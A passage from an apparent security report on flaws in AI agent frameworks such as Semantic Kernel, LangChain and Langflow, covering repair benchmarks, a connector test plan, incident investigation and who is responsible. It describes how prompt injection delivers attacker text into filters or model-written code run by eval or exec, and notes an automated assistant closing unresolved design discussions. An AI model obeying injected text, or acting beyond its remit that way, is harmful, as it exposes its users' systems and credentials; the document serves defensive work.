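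On average, the 20 pairings repaired 25.8% of the flaws that needed a model and 36.6% of the other 75. The best pairing, the agent OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41. Some agents could work only on Python projects, so they attempted fewer flaws. Adding up every attempt gives these rates by type of flaw:

| What the model produces | Flaws | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Code or expressions | 20 | 135 of 400 (34%) |
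| Database queries | 7 | 16 of 132 (12%) |
| Tool choices or arguments | 7 | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Text for display, such as HTML | 4 | 5 of 64 (8%) |
| Structured output for a parser | 3 | 33 of 60 (55%) |

Ma and colleagues suggest that flaws in generated code are easier to repair because the dangerous call, such as `eval()`, is easy to find. A query connector has no such line to remove, since it must keep running queries and reject only the harmful ones. The official repairs for flaws that needed a model were also larger, with a median of 43 changed lines, compared with 14 for the others.

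Of the 571 failed attempts, 469 produced a patch. Of these patches, 219 kept legitimate uses working but let at least one attack through, and another 120 blocked the attacks but broke a legitimate use. Together these two groups make up 72% of the failed patches, so a team that tested only attacks or only legitimate uses would have accepted many of them.

The researchers give an example of each error. One agent tried to repair LlamaIndex's SQLite flaw with a keyword ban, which also blocked harmless queries. Another worked on ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface that displayed model-written HTML without cleaning it. The agent added cleaning to the usual path for messages and stopped three variants of the attack, but messages that were already formatted bypassed the new code. The official repair cleans every message at the point of display, whichever path it took.

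These rates are a limited guide to what AI agents can repair today. Newer models have replaced those in the study, and the choice of model made a large difference. With OpenHands, the success rate was 7.3% for GPT-4o and 53.7% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The flaws date from 2023 to 2025 and have public repairs, so some models may have been trained on them. Most categories also contain only three to seven flaws, so a single unusual case can change a category's rate considerably.

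The gap between the two groups of flaws is also uncertain. The odds of a successful repair were 42% lower for flaws that needed a model, but only 22% lower when the researchers accounted for programming language, severity, year and other factors together. They report no margin of error for the 22% figure.

Replaying fixed outputs is a smaller weakness because it suits testing whether a patch works, although no fixed set can cover everything a model might write. The rule for choosing tests doesn't depend on the repair rates, and a connector team can adopt it directly.

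### A test plan for one filter connector

Suppose two travel agencies now share the hotel search, and each may see only its own hotels. Agency A owns the five hotels from the earlier example and a sixth, Valley Lodge in Andorra la Vella, at €130. Agency B owns Quiet Villa in Paris, at €100. The tester signs in as agency A and passes each filter below directly to the connector, with no model involved.

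| Test | Filter | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary search | City equals Paris and price at most 150 | Canal House and Garden Hotel |
| 2. Apostrophe in a value | City equals L'Aquila | Hilltop Rooms |
| 3. Query words inside a value | City equals Andorra la Vella | Valley Lodge |
| 4. Extra text after a quotation mark | City equals `Paris' PLACEHOLDER` | No hotels and no database error |
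| 5. Wrong type | Price at most "150" as text, then price at most `true` | Both rejected |
| 6. Undeclared field | `agency` equals B, then a field named `guest's rating` | Both rejected |
| 7. Brackets | Price at most 150 and (city equals Lyon or city equals Paris) | Canal House, Garden Hotel and River Inn |
| 8. Nesting | A valid filter four levels deep, then one with five | First accepted, second rejected |
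| 9. Size | A valid filter with 30 nodes, one with 31, then a message of 4,001 bytes | First accepted, others rejected |
| 10. Condition true of every hotel | Price at least 0 | Agency A's six hotels, without Quiet Villa |

Test 3 catches a crude keyword ban, because "Andorra" contains both "and" and "or". In test 7, a translator that lost the brackets would also return Grand Hotel, which costs €210. Test 9 matters because size limits are easy to forget. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports 36 previously unknown flaws that let attackers exhaust an agent's resources, in 16 of the 20 open-source agents tested.

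The tester should record both what reaches the database and what it returns. An empty result in test 4 could mean that the connector handled the value correctly, or that the query failed and the program hid the error. The recorded condition should be exactly `city = ?`, with the whole string sent separately as its value. When the connector rejects a filter, no query should reach the database.

To follow the same rule as Ma and colleagues, the team needs to see the security tests fail on vulnerable code. The old connector took Python text, so it can't run these filters. The team can instead put known errors into copies of the new one, which programmers call mutation testing:

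- If the connector pastes values into the SQL, tests 2 and 4 should fail.
- If it ignores brackets, test 7 should fail.
- If it omits the agency check, tests 1, 7 and 10 should return Quiet Villa.
- If someone "repairs" it by banning apostrophes, test 2 should fail.

If a copy passes every test, the plan has a gap. The team should also repeat test 10 as agency B on the same database connection. The only correct result is Quiet Villa. This catches an identity left over from the previous user.

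A few live runs can then check the route from the model to the connector. The tester asks the agent for hotels in L'Aquila and confirms that the apostrophe reaches the connector unchanged. In a separate run, a test listing contains a harmless instruction to search for Lyon, and the tester records whether the model follows it. These runs are worth repeating when the team changes the model, the framework or the tool description, because each change can alter the arguments the connector receives.

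The ten filters cover only errors that someone thought of in advance. The company has two implementations of the filter language, the small evaluator and the SQL translator, so a program can generate thousands of random filters and hotels, run them through both, and compare the results. Any difference points to an error in one of the implementations or to a rule the team never settled, such as whether capital letters matter.

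## Patching, investigating and settling who is responsible

After an advisory, the team has to find and replace every copy of the vulnerable code. It also has to find out whether anyone attacked the connector before the patch, because a connector that passes every test today may have run with the flaw for months. Microsoft's guidance on the Semantic Kernel search-filter flaw covers most of these steps and applies to other frameworks too.

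### Finding the vulnerable code

A list of installed packages shows whether an application has a version of `semantic-kernel` before 1.39.4. Someone then has to read the application's code to see whether its search plug-in uses the in-memory store.

The list has to include packages that other packages install. In Claroty's interview, Tal describes how the agent framework CrewAI called a PDF library to extract text from documents. The same call parsed images, fonts and compressed data with an old and vulnerable parser, and Tal doubts that CrewAI's developers realised this. A team that had installed only CrewAI would not have thought to check PDF software for flaws.

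Scanners can miss a flaw that nobody has published. Tal says Cloudflare confirmed two critical flaws in the software that runs its customers' code and paid bounties for them, but issued no CVE or advisory because of a project policy. Other companies can host that software themselves, and any that stayed on the January version would not learn from the release notes that they need the June one. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026) points out that scanners can still find some flaws that have no CVE, because they also use vendors' advisories and package data. But Cloudflare issued no advisory either, so only a team that upgraded routinely would have received the fix.

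If the application never uses the vulnerable feature, the team can upgrade at its normal pace. It should record why it concluded that the feature is unused, because a later code change may start using it. If the application does use the feature, the team should upgrade at once or switch off the affected tool until it can.

### The exposure period

An upgrade prevents new attacks but reveals nothing about old ones. Microsoft therefore advises working out a "vulnerable window" for each deployment, from the day a vulnerable version went live to the day the repaired one replaced it. Suppose a travel company ran its hotel finder on Semantic Kernel. Wiz gives the public dates in this table, and the company's own dates are invented:

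| Date | Event | Days exposed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | The company deploys a vulnerable version | 0 |
| 10 February 2026 | Microsoft releases version 1.39.4 | 162 |
| 19 February 2026 | The CVE appears | 171 |
| 10 March 2026 | Microsoft's security centre publishes its notice | 190 |
| 16 March 2026 | The company upgrades and restarts the agent | 196 |

The company upgraded within a week of Microsoft's notice, but its exposure lasted 196 days. No fix existed for the first 162 of those days, so faster patching could have shortened the exposure by at most 34 days.

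The restart matters because a running Python process keeps the old code in memory after someone installs a new package. Each test server or developer's laptop has its own exposure period, and restoring an old container image starts a new one.

Microsoft published search queries for its Defender security product along with its research in May. The queries look back 30 days. If the company investigating had run them on 16 March, they would have covered the period since 14 February and missed the first 166 days. If it had run them unchanged on 15 May, they would have covered only days after the upgrade. The company can extend the 30-day window, but that helps only if it has kept records from the previous September.

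### Searching the host

The flaw lets an attacker run code on the host, so Microsoft recommends checking the host for programs that the agent's process started, connections it opened to other machines, and files or settings that would let an attacker return. For example, a hotel search should not start a command shell. Wiz also suggests checking for malformed filters and Python errors in the application's logs, and for new files in temporary directories.

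Microsoft's queries need some adapting. They find the agent by looking for "semantic kernel" or a similar name in the process's command line or, in one query, its folder, so they may miss an agent started with `python hotel_agent.py`. The suspicious programs they list are Windows ones, such as `cmd.exe` and `powershell.exe`, so a team with Linux servers has to substitute names such as `sh` and `curl`.

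An attacker's code can also read a password and send it out from within the agent's own process, without starting another program. In that case, network connections are better evidence than a record of which programs were started. The hotel finder normally contacts a model provider and perhaps a mail server, so a connection to any other address needs an explanation.

If the company saved its tool calls, it can also check every past `city` value against a list of real cities. This would flag a city name followed by program code, but not L'Aquila, which contains an apostrophe but is on the list.

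The team should copy the logs and the disk before it upgrades, because replacing a container usually deletes whatever an attacker left in it.

After any suspicious finding, Microsoft advises treating the host as compromised, replacing every credential the agent could reach, and checking which other systems the host had access to. If strangers could reach the agent, it makes sense to replace the credentials even if the search finds nothing, since the logs may cover only a small part of the exposure period. The upgrade has to come first, and CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) gives the same order for a flaw in Langflow, a product for building agents, that exposed the key used to sign login tokens. If the team replaced the key while the flaw was still open, an attacker could steal the new one.

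### What a severity score leaves out

Semantic Kernel's search-filter flaw has a score of 9.9 wherever it occurs, but the danger depends on the application:

| Application | How outside text reaches the filter | Who could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly report on a fixed list of cities | It doesn't | Nobody, through this flaw |
| Search tool for staff | Staff messages and hotel descriptions | Employees and anyone who writes a hotel description |
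| Public chatbot without a login | Any visitor's message | Anyone on the internet |

The score assumes that an attacker has an ordinary account. For the public chatbot, the standard formula gives 10.0, only 0.1 higher, even though anyone on the internet can reach the flaw. Lutra Security's copy of the CVE record shows 10 even under the original assumptions, probably because of rounding.

Severity scores can also rank two flaws in the wrong order. Flowise, another product for building agents, had a model write Python to analyse tables, checked the code against a blocklist, and ran it without a proper sandbox. According to BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026), an attacker needed no account. That flaw scored 9.8. Semantic Kernel's scored slightly higher because it was rated on the assumption that an attack can spread beyond the vulnerable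 component.

A low severity score can be just as misleading. CrowdSec reports that the Langflow key flaw scored 8.7 under one version of the scoring system and 7.5 under another, because it was rated as only letting an attacker read files. But one of those files holds the key used to authenticate every user's login. CrowdSec saw attempts to exploit the flaw from 275 IP addresses in the last two weeks of August.

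LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure* page bases severity on what an attacker can realistically achieve. An application team can judge this more accurately than the framework's maintainers because it knows who can reach the tool. General estimates of how likely an attack is are less useful. In June, GCVE showed about a 0.1% chance that the Semantic Kernel flaw would be exploited within 30 days, based on EPSS, a system that predicts attacks. That forecast is for the internet as a whole and doesn't account for whether a particular company has put the agent on a public website.

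### Exploitation so far

Most evidence of real attacks concerns ordinary web flaws in agent products. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, list twelve Langflow flaws that attackers have exploited, eleven of them new to the list in 2026. They describe the flaws as missing login checks, unchecked file paths, code injection and similar errors, and attribute none of them to a prompt. By late August, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had included only six of the twelve in its catalogue of exploited flaws, so a team that patched from that catalogue alone would have missed the other six.

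Researchers at VulnCheck ran real, vulnerable Langflow servers as bait. One attacker got in eight days after a server went online and later ran a program that collected credentials. Another got in on 22 April, started mining cryptocurrency on 29 May and switched off the host's audit log on 10 June. By 25 June the second attacker was using the server to attack others. A search that day of the previous 30 days would have missed the break-in, and the local audit log would have had nothing for the previous two weeks. Logs therefore need a copy on another machine, and a gap in them is a reason to investigate.

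The attacks continued through the autumn. In September, SecurityWeek reported more than 360 attempts to exploit another Langflow flaw by attackers looking for secret keys and environment variables. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM, which relays requests to different models. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reports more attempts in October. Langflow 1.13.0 then fixed two more critical flaws that attackers could exploit without logging in, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

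There is much less evidence of attacks that reach a framework flaw through a model. Wiz knew of no confirmed attack on the Semantic Kernel flaw as of August, although working attack code was public. In SecurityBrief's *Attackers target AI agents with prompt & tool hacks* (2026), Check Point says attackers were already trying to extract agents' instructions and misuse their tools. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a later Check Point report in which detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of the prompts Check Point observed. Detections include failed attempts, and neither article shows anyone exploiting a framework flaw.

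Attacks of this kind may also be harder to detect. A bait server records what strangers send it over the internet, but an instruction hidden in an email to a company's private agent leaves traces in that company's own logs. The lack of known cases is a fair reason to patch exposed web products first, but it is weak evidence of how often attackers succeed through a model.

### A dataframe agent listed as patched

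Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, wanted to let readers ask questions such as which lightweight snowblower had the highest rating. It tried a LangChain component that has a model write pandas code to answer them, and asked the company Include Security to review the design. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes what the reviewers found.

The component had a known vulnerability, CVE-2023-39659, and the advice in the US National Vulnerability Database was to upgrade to LangChain 0.0.325 or later. The reviewers couldn't see how a patch could make such a component safe, so they read the new code. The patched code passed all but the last line of the model's program to `exec()` and the last line to `eval()`. A function with "sanitize" in its name removed only spaces, backticks and the word "python" from around the program.

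LangChain's developers had discussed restricted Python, containers and WebAssembly, but an automated assistant closed those discussions before anyone settled on a solution. The change that closed the vulnerability was described as deprecating the component, but it moved the code to an experimental directory, where it ran as before. Another vulnerability database, run by Snyk, also listed the flaw as fixed, even though the sample attack on its own page still worked.

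The databases were right only about the main `langchain` package, which no longer contained the code. Developers who used the component from its new location still had the flaw, but their scanners reported no problem. Consumer Reports reconsidered whether it needed a Python interpreter and began testing alternatives.

### What "fixed" can mean

| Meaning | Example | What the application team still has to do |
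|---|---|---|
| Removed | Spring AI took the expression language out of its in-memory store's filters | Confirm that every deployment runs the new version |
| Restricted | Langroid cleans expressions before it evaluates them | Watch for ways around the restriction and isolate the code |
| Switched off by default | LangChain's graph chain needs `allow_dangerous_requests` | Check whether the application switches it on, and with what database permissions |
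| Documented | LlamaIndex warns about its experimental components | Supply all the protection itself |

Only the first of these normally lets a team close the matter after upgrading. Langroid's table agent illustrates the problem with the second. In February 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026) reported a way around the sanitization that Langroid had added in May 2025. The bypass affected every version up to 0.59.31. One check returned "false" for bad input instead of raising an error. A team that had upgraded on time was still exposed more than eight months later, so it had to lengthen its estimate of the exposure period and search its records again.

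A team can check whether a fix removed expression evaluation by replaying a harmless model output against the new version. If the output contains a Python expression that adds two numbers and the component returns the sum, the component still evaluates expressions, even if the advisory is marked as fixed. The team then has to find out what limits those expressions.

### Who is responsible

Framework maintainers argue that some components run code by design and that developers must not give them untrusted input. Under LangChain's rules for vulnerability reports, as of December 2026, running developer-supplied code "as designed" is expected behaviour, and prompt injection counts only as a "delivery mechanism" for a flaw in the framework's own code. In 2024, the company's rules excluded its whole experimental package from bounties. A listing on the bug bounty site huntr shows that a report of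 code execution through prompt injection, rated critical, was eventually marked "informative".

Researchers reply that frameworks can't treat a model's output as trusted, because their purpose is to pass that output to other software. Callahan reports that Check Point's researchers assume injection will succeed and look for the vulnerability in what the framework does next.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Thacker (2025), a bug hunter, argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that prompt injection is usually a delivery mechanism and almost never the root cause, which is very close to LangChain's rule. The two sides still disagree about which components have a flaw that an injection can reach.

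The flaw in Semantic Kernel's city search was clearly in the framework, which itself turned the city into Python code. Developers could not have kept untrusted input out of that argument, because the tool's purpose is to take a city from the user. Microsoft's documentation also had not limited the in-memory store to prototypes. Microsoft accepted responsibility and fixed the code.

Responsibility is harder to settle for Langroid's table agent, because the agent is meant to evaluate the model's expressions. NVD's *CVE-2025-46724 Detail* says the agent may be vulnerable "if fed by untrusted user input", as in a public-facing application. That is fair warning to a developer who wants to put the agent on a website, but it is less useful to one whose users are all trusted employees, since the table itself may contain text from a stranger. If Langroid also offered a safer option, such as named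 calculations, a developer who still used free-form code would have chosen it over a real alternative.

LangChain's rules also exclude flaws that appear only when a developer relaxes a secure default. This is reasonable for most settings, but the graph chain runs only after the developer has relaxed such a default. Read literally, the rule could exclude every flaw in that chain, including an error in LangChain's own code unrelated to the risk the developer accepted.

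The maintainers' case is weakest for Google's Agent Development Kit. Callahan reports that a built-in development assistant let anyone who could reach it run code without logging in. Its address didn't appear in the list of applications, but the kit's own command for deploying to Google's cloud published it. Google at first refused to call this a bug, then made a partial fix and paid $3,133.70. As morphic notes, the refusal is known only from press reports. Google's reasons are not public. Google supplied the command that put the unprotected assistant on the internet, which is harder to defend than leaving it unprotected on a developer's own laptop, where that might be defensible. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32287 · Google · Agent Development Kit* describes a very similar flaw that did receive a CVE, though no public source connects the two.

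Application developers still have a large share of the work. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same application in CrewAI and AutoGen and attacked both. Most of the attacks worked regardless of the framework, because they exploited insecure design, poor configuration and unsafe tools. This is consistent with Check Point's findings, since Check Point was looking for errors in the frameworks' own code. LangChain's *Security policy* sensibly advises developers to assume that a model may use any permission it has, including permission to delete data.

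Maintainers and application developers should each be responsible for what they control. A framework's maintainers write the code that turns a tool call into an expression, rebuilds saved objects and sets the defaults, and few application developers read that code. The application's developer chooses the tools, users and permissions, which the maintainers can't see. When a component has to run model-written code, the maintainers should make isolation easy to switch on, and the developer has to use it. Some of LangChain's repositories now include a threat model file that lists the trust boundaries and the risks the maintainers have accepted. A developer can read this file before adopting a component. If there isn't one, the developer can ask the maintainers whether the component treats a model's arguments as untrusted.
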